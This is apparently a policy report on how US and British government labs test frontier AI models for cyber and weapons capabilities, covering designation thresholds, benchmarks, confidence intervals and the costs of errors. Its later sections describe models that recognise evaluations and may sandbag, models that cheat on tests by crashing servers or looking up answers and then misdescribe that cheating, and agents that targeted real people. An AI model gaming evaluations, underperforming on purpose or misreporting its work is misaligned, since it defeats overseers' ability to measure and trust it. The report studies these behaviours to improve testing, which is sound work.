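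On the day the order was signed, Rosen and O'Brien collected responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. Several wanted a wider trigger. One recommended adding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and the automation of research, so that the government would see these risks before they materialised. Another asked for the benchmarks to cover models that companies use only internally. CAISI's voluntary tests already include biology and chemistry, but under the order a worrying result in either field does not trigger the label. The unpublished August framework, which refers to undefined "national security risks", might be broader.

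### The levels in companies' own policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy defining which abilities would call for stronger precautions. The levels below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). OpenAI still used its framework's cyber and biology definitions for Astra.

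| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. Critical: attacks well-defended systems without human help | No formal level | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or does the whole job alone | Lower: helps people with basic technical training. Higher: helps expert teams cause harm far beyond past catastrophes | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
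| Loss of human control | A research area without levels | Models that people rely on heavily and that have opportunities for serious sabotage | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Automated AI research | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: full self-improvement | Replaces or greatly speeds up large, top-tier research teams | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or automates any team at a similar cost |

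Unlike the others, Google DeepMind's framework also has a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Anthropic had no formal cyber level when it withheld Mythos because of the model's cyber abilities. This suggests that a company free to act on its own judgment can be cautious without a written list of triggering capabilities. A government would find it harder to defend delaying a model without such a list, because the developer will want to know which rule its model has met.

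The policies list similar capabilities but set different thresholds, so "above the company's threshold" means different things for different companies' models. Their definitions are also too vague for a tester to apply directly, so a company has to choose benchmarks and decide what score corresponds to "meaningful help" or "severe harm". OpenAI calls its scores "indicative thresholds" and set some of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

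Companies must also decide how sure they need to be that a model has a capability before they act. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It immediately tightened security and paused work that did not meet the new rules, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. The June order's threshold could cover only models that have shown the relevant capability, or also those that might have it. The second rule is safer, but as models improve it would cover more of those that testers have not had time to study.

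### Three choices in writing a trigger

The label could depend on a model's absolute ability, such as whether it can complete a simulated attack, or on its uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the model than with the tools they already have. Uplift is closer to the harm officials want to prevent, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes other AI models, the first model at a new level provides a lot of uplift and the second provides almost none. GPT-5.5 might then not have received the label that Mythos received, although an attacker could have used either. If each new model were only a small step beyond the last, none would qualify, even as the total danger grew. OpenAI avoids this in its biology level by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic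 defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws, which was in effect an uplift argument with a current baseline.

The June order's wording seems to refer to absolute capability rather than uplift. That seems the better choice for a label, if only because measuring uplift properly requires experiments with groups of people, which are hard to fit into a few weeks before a release.

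**With or without safeguards.** Safeguards can make a model's test score understate its ability. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical knowledge and troubleshooting, below the threshold of 80%. It had refused to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. Its true ability lies somewhere between the two figures, because it might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

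Safeguards also differ between customers. OpenAI's programmes for vetted security workers remove some of the blocks that ordinary users face, and OpenAI sells a cyber version of GPT-5.6 that refuses less often. If the trigger took safeguards into account, the same model could qualify for the label when offered to one customer but not another. Its status could also change suddenly if somebody found a way around the filters or stole the model. It makes more sense to base the label on what the model can do without safeguards, and to consider safeguards when deciding who may use it.

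Whether a model gets the label could depend on whether the government counts its best performance or its average. Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ten long attack scenarios, with several attempts at each. Astra solved nine scenarios at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. Sol solved six, but its average was 27%. If the threshold were 50%, Astra would qualify on either measure, while Sol would qualify only if the government counted every scenario solved at least once.

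Repeated attempts can make a weaker model almost as useful as a stronger one. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In the British institute's 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded 30% of the time and Mythos 60%. Over five attempts, their chances of succeeding at least once would be about 83% and 99%, so the two-to-one gap nearly disappears. An attacker who can retry easily cares about the best result. The average matters more against a guarded network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders and the attacker may get only one chance. For finding flaws in software that anyone can download and study privately, best performance is clearly the right measure. A trigger based on it would still need to fix the number of attempts, since almost any model with some chance of success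 will eventually succeed if given enough of them.

### The same ability helps defenders

A cyber label applies to the models that defenders most want as well as those that officials most fear, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. Carlini and colleagues observe that the same improvements made Mythos better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

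The balance between the two sides depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws that models find, and repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. It was early in the usual 90-day period for fixes, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In September, Garrity counted 202 repairs in the company's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, and he could not explain the discrepancy.

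Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they do from older automated testing tools, but warn that attackers could have the advantage for a while if companies release such models carelessly. This is a reason to give defenders a head start. A few weeks would help a company that can fix its own software and send the update to every user, but would help much less at a rural hospital running old equipment, which may need months and outside help to install an existing fix.

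Restricting a model can also hinder defenders. OpenAI says filters for cyber misuse can block legitimate security work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by giving vetted users fewer restrictions. In October, Anthropic expanded its scheme to three levels of access, so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. Such schemes favour organisations with the time and staff to apply. Under the June order, the government and the companies would decide together which applicants to trust with covered models, so a label meant to identify a dangerous ability would also affect who can use that ability for defence.

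## How do government laboratories test a model?

Once officials have chosen which capabilities matter, testers turn each one into tasks that a model can pass or fail. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published accounts of how they do this. The NSA's test, on which the American label depends, is classified, so most of what outsiders know about government testing comes from these two civilian bodies.

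### The agreement

No federal law requires an American developer to hand over a model, so a test begins with an agreement. CAISI has agreements with five companies. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from 2024, now reflect "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records each side's intentions and is less binding than a contract, so a company could probably stop cooperating without breaking the law.

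NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and describes them in general terms. CAISI can test the companies' models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the companies. Testing can also take place in classified facilities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. The announcement does not break that figure down by company or subject, and several evaluations could concern the same model.

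The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. But the June order gave the classified cyber test to other agencies, so it is unclear whether a developer with a very capable model now deals with CAISI, those agencies or both.

### Which version, and where it runs

The simplest form of access is an interface through which testers send prompts to the developer's servers and get answers back, while the model's weights stay with the company. This is quick, but the company may be able to see the prompts, so testers cannot put anything secret in them. For secret questions, a copy of the model has to run on computers cleared for classified work. The developer then has to worry about theft, which is presumably why the order requires protections for models under review.

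Testers may need to inspect a model's internal calculations or train it further to bring out abilities that prompts alone would miss. NIST's announcement does not mention this kind of access, but it does report that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Frequently does not mean always, so some of the 40 evaluations may have tested models that still refused dangerous requests.

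AISI also switches off developers' cyber filters when measuring the most a model can do. It used to give models open internet access as well, but its *Incident Report* (2026) announced tighter controls after AI agents used that access to target real people and organisations.

### From a threat to a score

Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI system, what they want to achieve and where they would need help. The threat might be a criminal who has stolen one employee's password and wants to take over the rest of the company's network. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them", Cybersecurity Dive reported in May. He wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for as well as the names of the companies involved.

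AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows how testers turn a threat into a set of tasks. In "capture the flag" challenges, the testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A program can score the result by checking whether the model produced the flag. AISI sorts the challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

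Each of these challenges tests a single skill. A real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to complete a whole chain of steps. AISI limits how many tokens of text the model may process in each attempt. For Mythos Preview, the limit was 2.5 million on the easier challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on the ranges, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

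Someone also has to check the automatic scores by reading the record of what the model did, perhaps with the help of software. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a program that looks only for the flag would count a model that cheated as a success.

A benchmark covers only what its designers thought of. Expert red-teamers can follow up a promising answer with another question, or try a different route when the model refuses, so they can find dangers that nobody wrote into a task. But a threshold requires comparable results, and theirs are harder to compare because two experts may try quite different things. The June order calls for a "benchmarking process", which suggests fixed tasks, although the NSA could use experts too.

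Testers then compare the model with earlier models and with people. AISI estimates that its main range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. This estimate makes a model's result easier to understand, but it does not show how often human experts would succeed.

### One joint test in detail

In April 2024, the American and British governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Their institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 that December.

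*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a more recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights, but this was not a full pre-release test because people could already use the model.

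The first test asked whether the model could turn a known flaw into a working attack. It used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The benchmark records how far up a ladder the model gets on each flaw:

1. It reaches the faulty code and makes the program crash.
2. It reads and changes parts of the computer's memory that should be out of reach.
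3. It takes control of the order in which the program carries out its instructions.
4. It runs any code the attacker chooses, which is enough to hijack the target.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

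| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June |
| Flaws on which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable models |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 for GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the most capable American models |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most capable models |

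The testers disabled the safeguards around the American closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably do not explain its lower scores.

To place the models on a single scale, the testers used a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability score, *a*, and each task has a difficulty score, *d*. On the institutes' scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of the method, the odds are:

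10<sup>(*a* − *d*)/400</sup>

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A model 400 points above the difficulty has odds of ten to one and succeeds about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score was less certain than the other models' scores because it came from ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. They did not draw the same conclusion about well-defended targets. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end.

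Officials could reach opposite decisions from these results, depending on the threshold they set. Kimi K3 would qualify for a label that required a model to complete The Last Ones at least once. It would not qualify if the label required success in half of its attempts, or the ability to run code of its choice on at least one ExploitBench flaw.

The results came out a week after the launch, which suggests that cyber tests can easily fit into the order's 30 days once the tasks exist. Experts had to build the range, and it is already becoming less useful for telling the best models apart, because four publicly released closed models had completed it before Kimi K3 did.

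### Feedback, retesting and the report

The developer is usually the first party outside the government to benefit from the results. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, and a company that learns how testers got past its filters can fix them before release. The government may then test again, as CAISI did with the original and later safeguards on Fable 5.

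Capabilities need retesting too, because developers keep training a model after its first test. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on The Last Ones, and it also completed Cooling Tower, a range simulating an attack on industrial equipment that the first version had failed. With only ten attempts at each, luck may explain some of the difference, but AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what frontier models can do. Executive Order 14409 does not specify whether a new version of a model needs a new assessment. If officials tested Heron in March and Larkfield kept training it until May, the March result might apply to a weaker model than the one on sale.

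Testing ends with a report. CAISI's 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, includes an overall judgement of the model's cyber capabilities, CAISI's own measurements and a place for the developer's claims. The public has seen much less about the American models that CAISI tests under its agreements. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. In a letter of 30 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised those reports with the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

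The July assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 show that the pause was not total, at least for Chinese models. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

British reports have filled some of the gap. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Such reports may become rarer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Three days later AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, so it had some access to that model, though perhaps only after release.

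### What each agency adds

Hiring good hackers and biologists does not give a company access to government secrets. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to build national-security information into their evaluations. When Microsoft signed with CAISI, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not do such tests alone.

In cyber operations, the NSA has most of that knowledge. Its staff can presumably judge whether a model's exploit would work against a well-guarded target, and whether a technique is new or one that foreign spies already use. Testers can't learn either of these things from a simulated network without defenders.

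The Energy Department's laboratories have specialists in nuclear weapons, chemistry and biology. A model's instructions for making a dangerous substance may convince a general reader even if they wouldn't work. An experienced chemist can spot this, and can also recognise when a seemingly minor detail would save a weapon-maker months of work.

These specialists reach CAISI through the TRAINS taskforce. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. For example, if Larkfield submitted Heron, CAISI's staff could run the unclassified benchmarks while a laboratory chemist graded the model's answers about toxic agents and an NSA specialist examined the exploits. CAISI would then combine their judgements. The taskforce's published role is to coordinate, and the June order does not mention the taskforce.

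Cleared staff have to do some of this work because the test itself can contain secrets. A good question about nuclear weapons focuses on a step that builders find difficult, so the question alone would help someone who did not know which step that was. The marking scheme is even more sensitive. A model might also work out classified information from public sources, and a tester without clearance could not confirm that the answer was right. In cyber tests, the secrets might include unrepaired flaws or methods the NSA uses.

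The Federation of American Scientists points out that several federally funded research centres outside the agencies, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have the secure facilities and technical staff that classified evaluation requires.

### Turning nuclear expertise into a test

The best public example of this division of labour involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons and tries to stop other countries and groups from acquiring them. In April 2024 its experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it could help people develop weapons, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share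 sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of this work, the two sides tried to turn what the experts had learned into something Anthropic could use without seeing secrets. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

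The NNSA and Anthropic checked the classifier with invented prompts, because the NNSA could not reveal its classified knowledge and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

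The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons-related (the 3.8% of all prompts mislabelled divided by the 5.2% of weapons prompts missed). If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. Real conversations are almost all harmless, so a false-alarm rate too low to show up among 80 prompts could still produce many false alarms in daily use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic cleared them with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

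The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is some evidence that it works outside the invented examples, although deliberately alarming prompts from red-teamers may be easier to catch than prompts from a careful weapons engineer.

This was a test of a safeguard. Anthropic's account does not include what the NNSA's experts elicited from Claude during their year of red-teaming, which is what a designation based on nuclear capability would depend on. But the method could also help with designation. An agency could keep its hardest questions secret and give developers a less sensitive set, so that they had a rough idea of how their model would do.

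### What the NSA has not disclosed

Almost nothing about the NSA's benchmark is public except that it tests cyber capability. Outsiders do not know which tasks it contains, how many there are or what score a model needs. They also do not know whether the NSA removes a model's safeguards before testing, how many attempts and tokens it allows, or whether it uses any of CAISI's and AISI's existing ranges and benchmarks.

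Government laboratories have good reasons to keep their tasks secret. If the tasks leaked, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. Tasks built on unrepaired flaws would also be useful to attackers. These reasons apply much less to the testing conditions. AISI has published the number of steps in The Last Ones, the token limit, the number of attempts and the estimated human time. The NSA could release the same facts about its own test without giving away the answers. Developers could then run their own comparable tests before deciding whether to submit a model.

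## How sure can a test be that a model is above the threshold?

Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 40% could have produced that result by chance. Officials who compare a score with a threshold need to know how far chance could have moved the score. They also have to consider errors that extra attempts would not remove, such as leaked answers or a model that performed below its ability.

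### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of tasks of a certain kind, and Larkfield's Heron solves 56 out of 100. Those 100 tasks are a sample of the tasks that testers could have set, and a different sample would probably have given a slightly different score. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95% interval for its true rate is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

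For Heron this gives 0.56 ± 0.097, or about 46% to 66%. The threshold lies inside the interval, so the test does not show whether Heron is above it. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 56 or more about one time in seven.

Adding tasks narrows the 95% confidence interval slowly. Near a 50% threshold, a margin of 5 percentage points either way requires about 384 tasks (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²), and halving that margin requires four times as many.

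The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but cyber tasks often aren't, because a model that understands one program well will tend to solve every task that involves it. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench, for example, are in the same part of Chrome. If Heron's 100 tasks came in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they would give only about as much information as 33 independent tasks. The interval would then run from about 39% to 73%.

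Repeating the same tasks does not solve this problem. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to evaluation statistics, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Many repeats can measure accuracy on the benchmark almost exactly, but accuracy on the wider population stays uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of it. A security agency needs to know the wider accuracy, since attackers will not limit themselves to the NSA's tasks.

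Chance also affects rankings, which matter if the White House framework covers "state-of-the-art" models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Attempts and computing budget

A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, enough to move it from far below a 50% threshold to well above it.

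Testers can't safely work out a model's ten-attempt result from a single attempt. Suppose a model solves 10 out of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 10% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it will solve about 65 of them within ten attempts. If it always solves the same ten because it lacks a skill the others require, it will still have solved only ten. Most models are probably somewhere between these extremes, so testers have to run all the attempts. The attempts also aren't independent if the model can take notes from one to the next, which would usually improve its chances.

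A test's result also depends on how many tokens the model can process in each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models could process at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours.

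Newer models gained more from the larger limits than older ones did, so a test with a token budget that was adequate for last year's models may underestimate what this year's can do. If the score is still rising when a model reaches its token limit, AISI treats it as a lower bound. Extra computing doesn't always raise scores. On a set of health questions, for example, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

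The threshold should therefore fix the token limit as well as the number of attempts. Two laboratories could apply the rule "solves half the tasks within ten attempts of 50 million tokens each" in the same way, whereas "solves half the tasks" leaves both limits open. Public benchmarks are often less specific. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the leaderboards for two popular coding benchmarks specify no token limit, and one of them uses time limits instead. For a security test, the natural budget is what a plausible attacker could afford.

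### Bringing out the model's best

Good elicitation takes trial and error, but if testers keep adjusting the set-up until the model does well on particular tasks, the final score will overstate how well it does on tasks in general.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends making these adjustments on separate tasks that do not count towards the result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. A 100-task benchmark would then have only 20 to 30 scored tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 18 to 22 percentage points either way. NAAIMES notes that the tuning share can be smaller when there are many tasks, but a government that wants both good elicitation and a small margin of error still needs a large supply of tasks.

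### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model may have a motive to do this if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities and infers that a high score would lead to scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

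It is less clear that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested made little difference to what they did.

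Some outside testers have nevertheless lost confidence in their own results. The summary mentions one that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 50.6% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting mentioned being evaluated. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

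Both of those cases concerned good behaviour, which a model can fake. A high score on a capability test is still good evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat or already know the answer, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it may have underperformed deliberately. None of these findings shows a leading model failing a capability test by its own choice, but Astra underperformed undetected when OpenAI told it to, so testers can't rely on noticing deliberate underperformance.

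*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the underperformers. Further training can bring out hidden ability, but it also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. The paper still recommends further training. This ambiguity matters less for designation, because officials need to know what a model can do and don't have to establish why it did worse before. They would still have to make sure that the training revealed an existing ability rather than teaching a new one.

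### Leaked answers, cheating and easy tests

Test answers that leak into a model's training data inflate its scores, a problem known as contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that version, Astra still took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so leaks do not explain its whole lead. However, a test with 20 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points near a 50% threshold.

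A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. NIST cites work by Scale AI, an outside evaluator, in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced models' performance by about 15%. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past tests for cheating and found that, in at least 4.8% of the records from one internal cyber benchmark, the model succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. That error is almost as large as the sampling margin from 384 tasks, and adding tasks would not shrink it.

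Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
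| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

Asking a model whether it cheated does not help much. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described fewer than half of their own attempts to cheat as wrong. AISI reviews records by hand before publishing results. It warns that time pressure could make such checks difficult, and a 30-day review would create some of that pressure.

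Saturation is another source of uncertainty. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which would take a person 12 hours, that AISI could put only a very loose upper limit on their ability. A model that solves every task is clearly above a 50% threshold, but saturation makes it hard for officials to raise the threshold or to know how far above it a model is.

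Harder tasks are expensive to make. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a tougher version of one cyber benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). At those prices, 384 flaws would cost about $19 million to $38 million. The NSA may already know of unpublished flaws it could use, but keeping them secret for testing would mean leaving them unrepaired.

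### From the test to a real target

A precise score on a good benchmark may still poorly predict how a model performs outside it. Princeton researchers told NIST in 2026 that a study of 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs was consistent with field reports of AI agents doing worse in real use than expected from their scores.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, but AISI noted that it had got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery, and a human attacker could have helped it past the obstacle. A threshold based only on complete attacks would miss a model that can do almost all of the work for a competent criminal.

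### Which version did they test?

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A low score on an early checkpoint does not show that the model customers eventually get will be below the threshold. A high score is a better guide to the final model, though further training can occasionally make a model worse at particular tasks.

Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version with its guardrails removed. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days.

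The model can become more capable after release even if its weights stay the same. A developer may connect it to better tools or let it direct a team of assistants. Falling prices have a similar effect, since an attacker who could once afford 2.5 million tokens per task may later be able to afford 50 million. Officials should retest a model, or at least reconsider the old result, after any of these changes:

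- further training, especially in coding, reasoning or working without supervision
- new tools, permissions or ways of combining several copies of the model
- a new elicitation method that substantially raises similar models' scores
- a large fall in the cost of running the model
- an incident in which the model does something that it failed to do in the test

Developers release minor updates too often for each one to get a full test. In November 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on models it had already assessed, partly because it found no critical changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it had access to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise compares the model with Fable 5 and concludes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall.

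Comparing a new version's overall capability with an earlier version's saves time, but it can miss a gain in hacking ability. Small gains can also add up unnoticed if testers compare each version only with the one before. Comparing every update with the last fully tested version would be safer.

### The cost of each mistake

Testers can miss a dangerous model or wrongly designate a harmless one. If they miss a dangerous model, attackers may get it as soon as defenders do. The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, but that does not undo any break-ins that have already happened.

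On paper, a mistaken label under the June order only takes some of the reviewers' time and, if the developer agrees, leads to up to 30 days of early access. The practical consequences could be greater. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under its own policy, it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. Such safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. The delay and disruption were probably justified for Astra, but the same restrictions on a weaker model would cause similar delay and disruption for its users with much less benefit.

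Officials can take these costs into account by setting a pass mark that differs from the threshold. If missing a dangerous model costs *M* and labelling a harmless one costs *H*, they should apply the label whenever the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds:

*H* / (*H* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as costly, the label should apply at any probability above 10%. With 100 independent tasks, a 50% threshold and no earlier evidence about the model, that means a pass mark of about 44. If a mistaken label were nine times as costly instead, the pass mark would be about 57. The pass mark makes a large difference for models close to the threshold:

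| Pass mark out of 100 | Chance of missing a model whose true rate is 55% | Chance of labelling a model whose true rate is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1% | 62% |
| 50 | 13% | 18% |
| 57 | 62% | 1% |

Nobody can measure *M* and *H* precisely, so officials have to judge them. A low pass mark seems right for a label that leads only to early review, particularly since weak elicitation and sandbagging both lower scores. If the government uses the label to delay releases, officials could give models with middling scores a second, larger test before deciding.

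### What the decision record should contain

A good record would let another qualified team repeat the test and understand the decision. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs, the exact model version and the settings they tried and rejected. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks also asks for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that do not go beyond what the benchmark covers, according to ExecutiveGov. For the fictional Heron, the record might look like this:

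| Entry | Heron's record |
|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint of 20 February 2027, with safeguards off |
| Task set | 100 unpublished tasks on 100 different programs, none of them used for tuning |
| Budget | One attempt per task, with up to 50 million tokens; score still rising at the limit |
| Checks | Testers read all 59 apparent successes and rejected three that used shortcuts |
| Result and interval | 56 solved; 95% interval of 46% to 66% |
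| Safety margin | Threshold of 50%, with a pass mark of 44 because officials judged a miss nine times as costly |
| Decision | Covered frontier model |
| Dissent | One reviewer wanted a second test against active defenders before any decision |
| Retest | After further training, new tools or a tenfold fall in running costs |

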